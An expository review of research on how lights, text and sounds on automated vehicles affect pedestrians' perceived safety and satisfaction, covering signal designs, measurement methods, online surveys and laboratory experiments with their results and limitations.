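# Light, Text and Sound Signals on Automated Vehicles: Effects on Pedestrians' Perceived Safety and Satisfaction

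## The signals and how pedestrians' responses are measured

An automated vehicle (AV) drives itself, so nobody on board has to watch the road, and it has no driver to wave pedestrians across. Carmakers and researchers have proposed using lights, displays and loudspeakers instead. Any device on a vehicle that communicates with people outside it is called an external human-machine interface, or eHMI. The term dates from 2016, according to *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon, 2026). Google filed the first known patent for such a device in 2013. Most of the research concerns pedestrians, who are covered in 424 of the 620 publications collected in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026).

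An eHMI might make pedestrians feel safer, make the encounter more pleasant, or help them cross sooner, and it can have any one of these effects without the others. Actual safety is also separate from perceived safety, since a person can feel safe in front of a car that is not going to stop.

### An ordinary crossing

A pedestrian at the kerb can learn a lot from a car's motion, even before the driver deliberately signals. The car's speed and distance give its time to arrival, which is the number of seconds it would need to reach the pedestrian at its present speed. If the car holds its speed, this time falls by one second every second. If it brakes evenly to a halt right in front of the pedestrian, the time falls by only half a second every second, and if it is going to stop a few metres short, the time eventually starts to rise. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions* (2019) presents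 evidence from simulated and real traffic that such changes are powerful signals between drivers and pedestrians.

Deliberate signals are rare by comparison. For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) had observers at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich record 701 encounters in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same space at about the same time. Fewer than 1% of the vehicles sounded a horn or flashed their lights, and about 4% of drivers made a hand gesture. The researchers also questioned 144 pedestrians who had just crossed. About half of those in Leeds and Athens had used no cues from the driver, and only 27% of pedestrians reported using eye contact to show that they meant to cross. Most of the roads had a 50 km/h limit, and the researchers expect more gesturing where traffic is slower. Dey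 and Terken (2017) had reached a similar conclusion from video of busy traffic in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*.

Pedestrians take a driver's glance as a sign that the driver has seen them, which matters most at low speed and where nobody has clear priority. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren et al., 2018) reviews research in which pedestrians relied on eye contact in slow traffic and on the vehicle's behaviour in fast traffic. Drivers also respond to a pedestrian's gaze. In one experiment the paper cites, about 68% of drivers stopped for a pedestrian who sought eye contact, compared with about 45% for one who did not.

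People seem to overrate how much of the driver they can see. AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, recruited 360 people online and showed them photographs of one car at distances from 5 to 30 metres, in nine kinds of light. Two thirds had said beforehand that they try to make eye contact with drivers when crossing. Half the participants were asked where the driver was looking. At 15 metres, 91% of their answers were that they could not see, and even at 5 metres the figure was 60%. A photograph in a web browser probably shows less than a pedestrian at the kerb would see, so the exact distances are uncertain. But a car travelling at 20 mph covers 30 metres in a little over three seconds, and the researchers argue that pedestrians have already decided whether to cross by the time it is that close.

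When nobody is driving, pedestrians keep most of the information but lose the reassurance that a driver has seen them. Evidence on how much this loss matters is mixed, and researchers still dispute whether the car's motion alone is enough. AlAdawy and colleagues describe a Wizard-of-Oz study (an experiment in which a hidden human drives a car that participants believe drives itself) where most pedestrians managed to cross in front of an apparently empty car relying only on its motion. In another, which put a dummy steering wheel in front of a passive "driver", many people said they would not cross without confirmation that someone had seen them.

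### What the signals look and sound like

*Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) sorts proposed signals by the sense they target and by how literal they are. It divides visual signals into text, recognisable symbols, human-like features such as eyes or a smile, and abstract light, whose meaning is open to interpretation. It divides sound signals into speech and other sounds.

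The table gives one example of each common type of signal. The light band, bell and hum come from an experiment in *Multi-Modal eHMIs* (Dey, Senan and colleagues, 2024). For *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026) showed the other designs to focus groups of deaf and hard-of-hearing people and specialists.

| Signal | While the car drives on | While it yields |
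|---|---|---|
| Light band on the bumper | Steady cyan glow | The whole band dims and brightens, 0.75 times a second |
| Tracking light | Nothing | A cyan square at the foot of the windscreen points toward the pedestrian and follows them across |
| Symbol | Blank display on the bumper | A pedestrian symbol |
| Text | "DRIVING" | "YIELDING", then "STOPPED" |
| Face | A straight line for a mouth | The line curves into a smile |
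| Road projection | Nothing | A rectangle of arrows, up to 10 metres ahead of the car, whose far end comes to mark the stopping point |
| Bell | Silence | A repeated ding, 0.75 times a second, until the car is ready to leave |
| Hum | A steady, higher pitch | The pitch falls as the car slows, then holds at a low note |

Speech signals play a phrase such as "safe to cross" through a loudspeaker on the car. Listeners need no training, but they must know the language, and traffic noise can distort the words. Animated eyes, as on a Jaguar Land Rover concept, imitate the glance a driver would give.

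The light band is the most common design and one of the least self-explanatory, because its meaning is a convention and conventions differ between designs. The band in the table keeps pulsing while the car stands still and returns to a steady glow when the car is about to leave. The light bar that Xu and colleagues showed pulses slightly faster and goes dark once the car has stopped. Habibovic and colleagues put their strip at the top of the windscreen and also varied its lit length. A short segment in the middle is lit during automated driving. It grows outward to the full width when the car is about to yield, pulses slowly while the car waits, and shrinks back before the car sets off. A pedestrian used to a band that pulses while the car is stopped could reasonably wonder, on seeing one go dark, whether the car was about to pull away.

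Dey, Senan and colleagues based the hum on the artificial noise that European rules require of quiet electric vehicles. It combines three low tones, at 43, 65 and 87 hertz, and its pitch shifts by 3% of those base frequencies for every km/h the car loses while braking or gains while pulling away. Unlike a bell, which marks an event, the hum is continuous, so the pedestrian has to notice a change in the sound.

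The 2020 survey by Dey, Habibovic and colleagues covered 70 concepts from before June 2019, gathered from papers, patents, company showcases and informal designs. Of these, 68 used visual signals. Abstract light or shapes appeared in 48 concepts, symbols in 20, text in 16 and human-like features in 10, with some concepts using several. Twenty concepts (29%) used more than one sense, and only four of those used three. The survey records what designers had thought of by 2019, including some concepts that were never prototyped, and inclusion is not evidence that a concept works.

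Tran and colleagues later counted papers rather than design concepts. Their July 2025 search found 163 publications on light, 153 on displays, 47 on human-like features, 44 on sound and 37 on projection. Because one concept can appear in many papers and one paper can compare many concepts, these figures do not update the older counts. The statements that nearly all designs are visual and that about 30% combine senses, which papers were still repeating in 2024, therefore describe the field only as it was when the older counts were made. Little of the research in the newer count deals with sound, which appears in about one publication in fourteen. Few studies compare signals across the senses, and Tran and colleagues note that these comparisons rest on small samples.

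### Status, intention and instruction

The same strip of lights can carry different kinds of message. A status message, such as "driving itself", describes what the vehicle is or what mode it is in. An intention message, such as "I am stopping", describes what the vehicle will do next. An instruction, such as "walk", is about what the pedestrian should do. The windscreen strip of Habibovic and colleagues uses the short segment in the middle for status and the growing and shrinking light for intention. The design deliberately omits instructions.

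One argument against an AV telling pedestrians to walk is that it may not know about every danger. A stopped car can truthfully signal that it has stopped, but displaying "walk" also implies that the next lane is safe to cross, where a motorcycle may be approaching. Tran and colleagues compared 55 reviews and taxonomies of the field and found broad agreement on this point, along with a further argument that several pedestrians may see the same display and the advice may suit only one of them. The literature calls messages about the vehicle allocentric and messages about what the pedestrian should do egocentric. Pedestrians sometimes prefer egocentric messages, which is understandable because "walk" saves them from having to infer whether they can cross.

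In the 2020 survey, 39 of the 70 concepts (56%) included the vehicle's intention in the message about who goes first. Sixteen had a distinct signal for automated driving, for which some carmakers now propose cyan lamps. Advice or instructions appeared in 29% of the concepts, though only seven concepts relied on advice alone. Examples include "please cross" and an Audi concept that used a laser to spell "Stop!" at pedestrians. A Mercedes-Benz concept from 2015 in effect gave an instruction without words by projecting a zebra crossing onto the road in front of the pedestrian and playing a sound as a cue to cross.

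The three types of signal can overlap. Nissan showed a car with "after you" in its windscreen, which is hard to read as only information about the car. Abstract signals are even more ambiguous. Dey, Habibovic and colleagues point out that a pedestrian can take a light that means "yielding" as an invitation to cross, and they counted a signal as advice only where it had an obvious element of instruction. Even the car's intention can be unclear. Lee and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which participants rated a pulsing light with a fast sound as the best signal for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving".

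### What researchers measure, and what each measure misses

Perceived safety is how safe a pedestrian feels about crossing, regardless of the actual danger. The simplest way to measure it is to ask. Lee and colleagues had pedestrians choose one of four steps from "very unsafe" to "very safe" right after a real crossing, and laboratory studies collect similar ratings after a video or a simulated street. A single rating doesn't show how the feeling changed over several seconds, and pedestrians give it after they know how the encounter ended. People are also bad at explaining their own behaviour. AlAdawy and colleagues suggest that pedestrians look at the windscreen, see the car slow down, and conclude that their gaze stopped it. Pedestrians can also be wrong about why an encounter felt safe.

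Participants report their willingness to cross moment by moment, so the measure doesn't rely on their memory. In the experiment by Dey, Senan and colleagues, 29 participants each stood in front of a 55-inch screen, watched a car approach from about 200 metres away, and moved a slider between 0 (no willingness to cross) and 100 (total willingness). A computer logged the slider's position ten times a second, producing a curve that shows when willingness fell and when it recovered. In a cruder version, used in virtual reality, participants hold down a button for as long as they feel safe to cross, which records when they feel safe but not how sure they are.

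The slider reading is a continuous self-report, so it is generous to call it an objective stand-in for the feeling of safety, as the paper does. Participants also did not have to act on their reading by stepping into the road. They had each signal explained before its trials and were told that they could always trust it, so the curves show responses to a signal that people had learned and believed in. The light band began to pulse 60 metres from the pedestrian, and the car began to brake at 45 metres. At 50 km/h, the signal therefore came about one second before the braking, and a pedestrian might gain from the early notice whatever form it took.

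Crossing initiation time is a behavioural measure of how long a pedestrian takes to start crossing after a set moment in the vehicle's approach. Xu and colleagues recorded when participants in virtual reality stepped into the road, and also counted early steps. The measure doesn't require anyone to interpret a feeling, but it depends on when timing starts, so times measured from when the signal comes on are not comparable with times measured from when the car stops. A short time can mean either that the pedestrian understood the car quickly or that they trusted it too soon. Some people wait for a complete stop out of habit, and for them a signal could remove every doubt without changing the time.

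Satisfaction, meaning how pleasant and welcome a pedestrian finds the signal or the encounter, calls for questionnaires. The User Experience Questionnaire has 26 items, which combine into six scales, each running from -3 to +3:

- attractiveness, the overall impression;
- perspicuity, how easy the thing is to understand and learn;
- efficiency, whether it works without needless effort;
- dependability, whether it seems predictable;
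- stimulation, whether it is interesting to use;
- novelty, whether it seems inventive.

The last two scales don't suit a road crossing well. A brake light scores poorly on novelty, for example, but that isn't a flaw. Dey, Senan and colleagues also had participants fill in the questionnaire for the car without any signal as a baseline, but a plain car is at an obvious disadvantage on a scale like novelty.

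The Van der Laan acceptance scale, which vehicle researchers often use, is shorter. It has nine pairs of opposite words and gives two scores from -2 to +2, one for usefulness (from pairs such as useful and useless) and one for satisfaction (from pairs such as pleasant and unpleasant). Separate scores help because a warning sound can be both useful and unpleasant. Neither questionnaire measures whether the pedestrian judged the traffic correctly.

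Bodily measures could reveal responses that people do not report, but they remain uncommon. A review by Tomitsch and co-workers covered only nine articles on pedestrians and AVs. Most of these tracked gaze, and some recorded brain activity.

Different measures can lead to different conclusions about the same signal. In a hypothetical example, Ana meets the same car twice, first with no eHMI and then with a light band that pulses and a bell that rings as the car yields. When the car is 20 metres away, her slider is at 25 on the first approach and 70 on the second. Both times she steps out one second after the wheels stop, out of habit, and rates the crossing "safe" because the car did stop. She gives the signal +2 for perspicuity but -1 for attractiveness, and on the acceptance scale +1 for usefulness but -1 for satisfaction, because the bell annoys her. A researcher who used only the slider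 would report a large benefit, while one who used only a stopwatch or a safety rating would report none. A researcher who asked only about pleasantness would advise against the bell.

If the band pulses by mistake while the car keeps its speed, Ana again moves her slider up to 70, and if she trusts the light enough to give up her habit, she steps out sooner than before. The slider and stopwatch results make the signal look successful even though she is in danger. Detecting that danger requires measuring the car's distance and speed as she steps off the kerb.

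Differences like these are one reason nobody can simply average the studies. Tran and colleagues considered a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments into one estimate, but decided against it because measures with the same label worked differently from study to study, the settings ranged from virtual reality to public roads, and some papers didn't report the size of the effects they found. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon propose a common set of 223 questions in seven categories, including cost, accessibility, position on the vehicle and readability. It is mostly a checklist for grading a design, and much of it can be completed without pedestrians. The part that involves pedestrians measures the share who understand every signal after nine encounters, which is a better test of whether people can learn the signals than of whether they understand them the first time.

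## Surveys and online rating studies

Participants in an online study need only a browser, so researchers can compare far more signals than they could build and test on a street. Participants look at pictures or videos of an approaching car and then rate it, choose what they would do, or press a key when they would feel safe to cross. A wrong answer has no consequences for them. These studies are best at showing how people interpret a signal when they first see it and which of several designs they prefer.

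### One experiment with 276 videos

For *How should external human-machine interfaces behave?*, Bazilinskyy, Kooijman and colleagues (2021) paid each participant 22 US cents to watch about 40 ten-second videos, picked at random from a set of 276. The silent videos showed an empty car approaching at 50 km/h on a road without other traffic, as seen by a pedestrian on the kerb. The car either began to brake 35 metres away and stopped, or drove past. Participants held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. Of the 2,231 participants, the researchers removed 797 whom they suspected of cheating or whose videos had played badly, leaving 1,434 people in 91 countries.

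The main measure was the share of time that participants held the key between the fifth and eleventh seconds of the video. A good signal raised this share when the car yielded and lowered it when the car drove on.

| What varied | When the car yielded | When the car drove on |
|---|---|---|
| Colour: red, green or cyan | People felt safer with green or cyan than with red | People felt less safe with red than with green or cyan |
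| Message: WALK, DON'T WALK, WILL STOP, WON'T STOP or a light bar | People felt safest with WALK, then WILL STOP, then the bar | Both texts deterred people more than the bar did, but not when all three were red |
| Position: bumper, roof or windscreen | People felt safest with the bumper, then the roof, then the windscreen | The windscreen deterred people less than the roof |
| Activation distance: 50 or 35 metres | No significant overall effect | A small effect |
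| Distraction beside the road | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Much of the participants' response followed the car's motion. Four seconds into the video, 57% of them were holding the key. Many let go as the car came nearer and pressed again once it was clearly braking. When the car kept going, even a red signal made little difference compared with no signal, presumably because people could see that the car wasn't slowing down.

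Carmakers like cyan because it has no established meaning in traffic, but participants responded to it much as they did to green. If a cyan lamp is meant to show only that the car is driving itself, a pedestrian could mistake it for permission to cross while the car keeps going. The shade may partly explain the similar responses, because the researchers followed existing prototypes and used aquamarine, which is closer to green than pure cyan is. In an earlier online survey by Dey and co-workers, people found pure cyan neutral, although some thought it was close enough to green to be taken as a yielding signal.

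The windscreen probably did badly because viewers saw the message there at an angle. In an earlier eye-tracking study, however, viewers' eyes wandered least when the message was on the windscreen, where people tend to look for a driver. The bumper's advantage may also depend on the road being empty, since in a line of cars the vehicle in front can hide a low display.

At 50 metres, the signal came on 1.1 seconds before the car began to brake. Averaged over all the designs, this earlier timing made little difference, but with two of them people felt less safe when the signal came on early. A red bar made more people let go of the key when it lit up early, and a green or cyan WALK made more people press the key when it appeared late. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that people can recognise a colour from farther away than they can read words, and that they notice a new message more easily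 when the car is close. A light bar combined with text might therefore work better than either alone. The researchers had not predicted this pattern and found it while exploring the data, so it needs to be replicated.

The distractions, a billboard with moving pictures and a flickering sign, were mild compared with those on a busy street. At any given time, about 7.5% of participants were holding the key in front of a car that was not yielding, perhaps because they had misunderstood the task or stopped paying attention. The ranking of the designs is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. It also seems to be similar across countries, since the average results for the different messages correlated at 0.93 to 0.98 between the four countries with the most participants (Venezuela, the United States, India and Turkey).

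### Why text and green score well

Nobody explained the signals to the participants before the videos, which gives text an advantage over a light bar. The earlier *Survey on eHMI concepts* (Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter, 2019) showed people 28 images, videos and patent drawings of designs from industry, and they generally found text the clearest. Among the designs without words, a zebra crossing projected onto the road was clear, but lights were relatively unclear, and a considerable share of people mistook wordless signals for sensors. Designs are hard to compare fairly using company publicity, so the researchers controlled the wording and colour in a second survey. "Walk" in green persuaded the largest share of people that they could safely cross.

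*External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles from Pedestrians’ Perspective* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports the same preference in a smaller Chinese study. Of the 90 participants, 85 gave valid answers. Participants watched animations of a car with six kinds of signal, each with a green version for "cross" and a red one for "do not cross", and rated them from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 5 (extremely satisfied). Text averaged 4.09 and text with a symbol 3.86. A symbol alone averaged 3.05, a miniature traffic light 2.99, moving arrows 2.65 and a tick and cross 2.51, but the differences among these four were not statistically significant.

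These scores measure satisfaction more than perceived safety, although 68.5% of participants said they would feel safer crossing if a signal had features such as green, text, symbols or movement. People over 60 rated text higher than younger adults did, and people without a driving licence rated it higher than those with one. Participants who were extremely unfamiliar with traffic rules also rated it highly. These results would be expected if text appeals to people because it requires no knowledge of signs or conventions.

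Almost everyone has learned from traffic lights that green means go, and pedestrians respond faster and more accurately to a green walking figure than to a red one. A green WALK therefore conveys the same message through both its color and its text.

Part of this advantage may fade with practice. In one experiment cited in the 2019 survey, participants learned to understand an ambiguous moving light after only a few trials. Not everyone prefers text, either. In a study by Xu and colleagues, deaf and hard-of-hearing people and specialists liked abstract light best among the visual signals, though only about a dozen people gave ratings.

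### Whose green, and who should walk?

A light on a car moves with the car, unlike a traffic light, which stands beside the road and faces the people it is meant for. A pedestrian therefore has to work out whether a green light on a car means that the pedestrian may go or that the car is going. Some engineers have proposed green front brake lights because it may be safe to cross in front of a braking car, while others have proposed red ones because the car is stopping.

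In a 2017 study by Zhang and co-workers, a strip on the car glowed a steady green while the car waited and showed moving red light while it drove. Participants instead linked green with a moving car and red with a stopping one. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, red made most people less willing to cross. The designs differed in more than colour, but the conflicting results are reason enough not to rely on colour alone. Bazilinskyy and co-workers later tested 729 colours on still images and concluded that green suits "please cross", while neither green nor red suits "please do not cross". Some people took red for a front brake light. If a car uses red to mean that it will not stop, that mistake could lead someone to step out in front of it.

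Text can help clarify whether a signal refers to the pedestrian or the vehicle. "Walk" plainly addresses the pedestrian, and readers of "will stop" can guess that it refers to the car. With symbols, Guo and colleagues report that participants needed extra time to decide whether the arrows, ticks and miniature traffic lights referred to them or to the vehicle. But "walk" does not specify which pedestrian, and it is an instruction. Volvo has recommended against telling others what to do, to avoid confusion, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that the wording people find clearest also raises problems of liability and legibility.

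Language is a further obstacle, and the 2021 experiment probably understates it. The participants came from 91 countries, but the study was in English, so anyone who could follow the instructions could probably read WALK. The results can't show how well the word would work for a tourist who reads no English or for a young child. Even fluent readers find text hard to make out at a distance and have to look straight at it, while a coloured light can catch their attention from the side.

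### Three interfaces in a French survey

For *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier (2023) asked 731 people in France to imagine crossing in front of an AV, first without any signal and then with each of three interfaces, two on the vehicle and one that was part of the road. Short presentations with still images and sound explained how each interface worked.

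| Interface | Where it is | How it signals a safe crossing | Perceived safety (1 to 6) | Liking (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.27 | – |
| BOLD | On the vehicle: three LED bands, two on the windscreen and one on the grille | Green and white arrows with pedestrian symbols | 3.83 | 6.43 |
| Alfy | On the vehicle: a driver in a cap, displayed on the windscreen, who speaks in a man's voice | Green clothes, open arms and a smile | 3.99 | 6.19 |
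| Sirocco | On the road: connected poles every five metres | Traffic lights with countdowns, plus patterns projected onto the road | 4.02 | 6.35 |

All three interfaces raised perceived safety by roughly half a standard deviation. The differences between them were much smaller, and the 0.03-point gap between Alfy and Sirocco is too small to guide a choice. Sirocco's poles could also detect vehicles and, if necessary, stop them, so people may have felt safer because of that protection rather than the lights.

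Participants felt safer with Alfy than with BOLD but liked BOLD more. When they instead ranked the interfaces by how much each would increase their safety, Sirocco came first, BOLD second and Alfy last, which reverses the order of the two vehicle interfaces in the safety ratings. Bonneviot and colleagues argue that human features reassure pedestrians, which fits the ratings but not the rankings. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the human features, because Alfy differed from BOLD in its voice, gestures and position.

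In one dangerous case in the survey, a second car overtakes the stopped one while someone is crossing, and the interface flashes a red warning. Participants rated how much this warning would make them want to cross on a scale from 1 to 6, and the averages ranged from 3.35 to 3.49. The researchers conclude that people would cross despite the danger. But the averages are just below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, and the question is an odd one to ask about a warning, so the answers may reflect confusion as much as misplaced trust.

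### Preferences in China, Germany and the United States

Researchers at Volkswagen and Delft University of Technology compared a wider range of technologies in *Exploring Universal and Cultural Preferences for Different Concepts* (Wesseling, Mugge and colleagues, 2020). They showed videos to 710 people (251 in China, 239 in Germany and 220 in the United States). Four of the seven technologies were on the car: a display with moving symbols, an LED bar, loudspeakers that aim sound at one spot, and a suspension that exaggerates how the car's body tilts when it changes speed. The others were an assistant on the pedestrian's phone, lights embedded in the road, and augmented reality, which adds images to the pedestrian's view of the street.

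Wesseling (2025) gives the detailed results in a doctoral thesis, *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human*. The trust score combined two questions, whether people would feel safer in traffic and whether they would find the interaction comfortable, so it comes close to measuring perceived safety. On a scale from 1 to 7, the display averaged 5.06, the lights in the road 4.48, augmented reality 4.36, the LED bar 3.98, the phone assistant and the aimed sound about 3.8 each, and the tilting suspension 3.43. The display used symbols, so its lead is not further evidence for text. A carmaker could not provide the lights in the road or augmented reality by fitting something to the outside of a car.

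Chinese participants gave higher scores in general, with an average usability score of 5.37, compared with 4.27 in the United States and 3.50 in Germany. Some of that gap may come from differences in how people use rating scales, so the ranking of signals within each country is more informative. The display clearly scored highest in Germany and the United States. In China it had no clear lead for urgent warnings, for which the lights in the road, augmented reality and sound scored about as well. People in all three countries especially wanted to know that the car was giving way and had detected them.

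About 61% of participants preferred that the car describe its own status or behaviour ("I brake, I see you"), while 39% preferred that it give advice ("You can cross"). The split was similar in each country. The thesis calls the first option "egocentric", a term usually applied to the second, and its summary links the preference to the pedestrian's point of view. The wording of the question is therefore a safer guide to what participants preferred than the thesis's description of the result.

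This seems to contradict the 2021 experiment, in which WALK worked better than WILL STOP, but the two studies measured different things. Here people had time to state a principle, whereas the 2021 experiment recorded how they reacted within seconds to a car coming toward them. People can believe that cars shouldn't give orders and still respond fastest to an order.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

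In most of the more recent surveys, people felt safer with signals and liked familiar ones. For *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025) asked 153 people how they would act at a zebra crossing without traffic lights as an AV approached. Participants answered once for a car without signals and once for a car with a text display, a pedestrian silhouette, an outward-facing speedometer, a label marking it as automated and a loudspeaker. With the signals, 80% felt safer, but 15% felt less safe.

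The share who would cross immediately rose from 0.65% (one person) to 8.5% (13 people), while the share who would wait for the car to stop and then cross in front of it fell from 41% to 30%. Marcus and colleagues describe this as greater confidence. It also means that more people would step out before the car had shown that it would stop, and a written scenario can't test whether that would be safe. Because all five features appeared together, the survey also can't show which of them caused the change.

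Participants ranked the text display as most necessary, the car's own movement second and the loudspeaker last. In written comments, however, many stressed that sound was important for people with impaired vision. Many also found the design cluttered, and some asked for universal symbols or raised the needs of people who cannot read or who speak another language.

In *A Collaborative Crowdsourcing Method for Designing External Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, Cumbal, Göransson and colleagues (2026) had members of the public design the signals. Participants sketched ideas online and built on one another's work, and an expert gave feedback between rounds. The researchers then made one design from the most frequent suggestions and another from the ideas that the expert rated highest. They compared both designs with a third, which combined a light band with animated eyes, using videos of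 an automated vehicle on a crowded street without traffic signals.

The popular design did best on how quickly people pressed a key to show they felt safe to cross and on a short user experience questionnaire. The expert-approved design came second. Participants had consistently favoured familiar, standardised signals, so this result supports the idea that familiarity explains much of the success of text and green. Cumbal and colleagues treat a fast keypress as a sign of quick understanding, but acknowledge that it also reflects how safe or comfortable people feel. They tested only the visual parts of the designs, although participants had also suggested other kinds of signal, including touch.

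### Ratings without traffic

Surveys can show whether people understand a message, which version they prefer and whether they expect to feel safer with it. They are less reliable for estimating how much safer people would feel. In both the French survey and the one by Marcus and colleagues, all participants rated the car without signals first. This order could have raised the ratings of the car with signals, because by then participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to learn and had more time to get used to the idea of a driverless car.

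Even within an online study, people who feel safer do not necessarily decide to cross sooner. For another part of the thesis, Wesseling showed people in China and Germany a crossing signal with five levels of carmaker branding. Average perceived safety fell from 5.92 out of 7 without branding to 4.53 with the most branding, but the time people took to decide to cross did not change significantly. Chinese participants felt safer than German ones overall (5.44 compared with 4.86) but took almost twice as long to decide (14.0 seconds compared with 7.5).

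Online participants also have little else to look at, so their answers can't show whether a pedestrian would notice the signal. Bazilinskyy and colleagues raise this concern about their own results, citing road research in which people tended to overlook signals that were not very bright. Only 24 of their 276 videos paired a message with the wrong vehicle behaviour, mainly to keep participants alert, so the results are weak evidence of how far people would trust a false WALK message.

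Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues (2024) had 24 people in Germany repeatedly encounter AVs with signals in virtual reality, and ran an online study with 28 people in Germany and the United States. Perceived safety, trust and understanding rose with repeated encounters in both countries. A single survey may therefore underestimate how safe people will feel once they know a signal, especially an abstract one they have to learn.

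## Laboratory experiments with visual signals

In a laboratory, researchers can have a car brake the same way repeatedly, with and without a signal, and record how a pedestrian responds as it approaches. Each participant usually sees several versions of the signal, often in an order that varies between participants. Researchers can then compare each person's responses to the different versions, which matters because some people are far more cautious than others, whatever the car displays.

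In video experiments, participants watch an approaching car on a screen and report how willing they are to cross. In virtual reality experiments, they wear a headset that shows a computer-generated street, and the view changes as they turn their heads. Some of these experiments keep participants on the kerb. Others let them cross the virtual road by walking across an empty room, so researchers can also time the crossing and record where they look.

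Neither method puts participants in danger. Earlier research suggested that virtual reality can make pedestrians too aggressive, which is partly why Tian, Luo and Tan (2025) used film of a real road instead in *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*. Participants may also come to expect every car to stop, so some researchers include cars that drive on.

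### When a signal can add information

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) brakes evenly at 2.4 m/s² to stop right in front of a pedestrian. It takes about 40 metres to stop (its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate) and about 5.8 seconds (its speed divided by the braking rate). If a light comes on 15 metres before the braking starts, the car covers those 15 metres in about 1.1 seconds. During that time it moves like a car that is not going to stop, so the pedestrian can tell the two apart only by the light.

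| Moment | Distance from pedestrian | Speed | Time to arrival | Time to arrival if the car never brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 55 m | 50 km/h | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Braking starts | 40 m | 50 km/h | 2.9 s | 2.9 s |
| 1 second later | 27 m | 41 km/h | 2.4 s | 1.9 s |
| 2 seconds later | 17 m | 33 km/h | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 4 seconds later | 4 m | 15 km/h | 0.9 s | Already past |

Braking takes time to become obvious. One second after it starts, the car's time to arrival is only half a second longer than if it had kept its speed, and the pedestrian has to notice this difference while viewing the car almost head-on. After four seconds, the car is close and slow, while one that had kept its speed would have passed about a second earlier. The light can therefore add the most information in the 1.1 seconds before braking and the first second or two of braking. After that, it mainly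 confirms what the pedestrian can already see.

The head start helps only if the pedestrian can make out the signal from 55 metres away and would not have crossed without it. The car must also have decided to yield more than a second before it starts to slow.

A late signal can still help if it is unclear whom the car is slowing for. In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) studied this ambiguity in an experiment where a car slowed either for the pedestrian or for traffic ahead.

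The figures in the example are close to those researchers use. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, the yielding cars braked at 2.24 or 2.99 m/s², and the signal came on one second before or after braking began.

### Four signals at three distances

De Clercq and co-workers (2019) ran an early test of this kind of timing. Their 28 participants, whose average age was 25, wore a headset and stood beside a virtual two-lane road with no zebra crossing. About 340 vehicles approached at 50 km/h over half an hour, and one in every seven or eight yielded. In *External human–machine interfaces*, De Winter and Dodou (2022) later made this experiment central to their argument for signals.

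A yielding car began to brake 35 metres from the participant, at 3.5 m/s², and stopped 7.5 metres away. Its signal changed at 50 metres (before braking), 35 metres (as braking began) or 20 metres (during braking). The earliest signal came 1.1 seconds before braking, as in the example.

The researchers compared cars that had one of four signals with a car that had none. When the car yielded, a lamp changed from green to light cyan, a bar of light swept from left to right, a face began to smile, or a display showed WALK. Participants held a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. Afterwards, they looked at still images of each signal, said whether they would feel safe, and ranked the signals by preference.

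| Signal | Share of time participants felt safe while the car yielded | Felt safe on seeing the "yielding" image | Felt safe on seeing the "driving on" image | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 3 of 28 (one image only) | – | 4.61 |
| Front brake lamp | 74.0% | 18 of 28 | 7 of 28 | 2.79 |
| Moving bar | 74.4% | 17 of 28 | 4 of 28 | 2.46 |
| Smiling face | 74.8% | 22 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 2.25 |
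| WALK | 76.2% | 27 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 2.89 |

All four signals raised the share of time that people felt safe by about ten percentage points, with no statistically significant differences between them. This gain is an average over more than eight seconds, including several when the car was standing still and most people felt safe anyway. The effect was much larger while the car was approaching. When it was 20 metres away, between one and five of the 28 participants felt safe with no signal or a late one, compared with between 11 and 20 with the two earlier timings.

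Averaged across the four signals, people felt safe 79% of the time when the signal came earliest, 76% when it coincided with braking and 70% when it came late. With the earliest timing, more people pressed the button before the car began to slow, so they were relying on the signal alone. That was reasonable only because the signals in this experiment were always accurate.

WALK worked from the first encounter, while people needed practice with the other three signals. It was also the clearest signal in the still images, yet it had the worst average preference rank of the four. The brake lamp was the most misleading, perhaps because it was green while the car kept going. Some participants found the headset's resolution too low to read text at a distance, which may have worsened WALK's results.

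The signals made no significant difference when the car drove on. Participants felt safe for 17% to 20% of the time with a signal and for 19% without one. A signal that stayed in its "driving on" state gave no additional protection against people stepping out in front of the car. The original results don't support De Winter and Dodou's statement that the signals also made people feel less safe in front of cars that kept going.

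### How much of the gain is a head start?

*Impact of External Human–Machine Interface Communication Strategies of Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes an experiment in Germany in which 62 people, unlike de Clercq's participants, walked across a virtual street. They pressed a button when they decided to cross and then set off. The cars approached at 30 km/h, and those that yielded began to brake 21 metres away.

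When the car had a changing light band, participants decided to cross after 10.26 seconds on average, compared with 10.89 seconds when it had no light. They were also more certain of their decision (4.62 compared with 4.07 on a five-point scale). The light came on 5.3 metres before the car began braking, which is 0.64 seconds at 30 km/h and about the same as the 0.63 seconds by which participants decided sooner.

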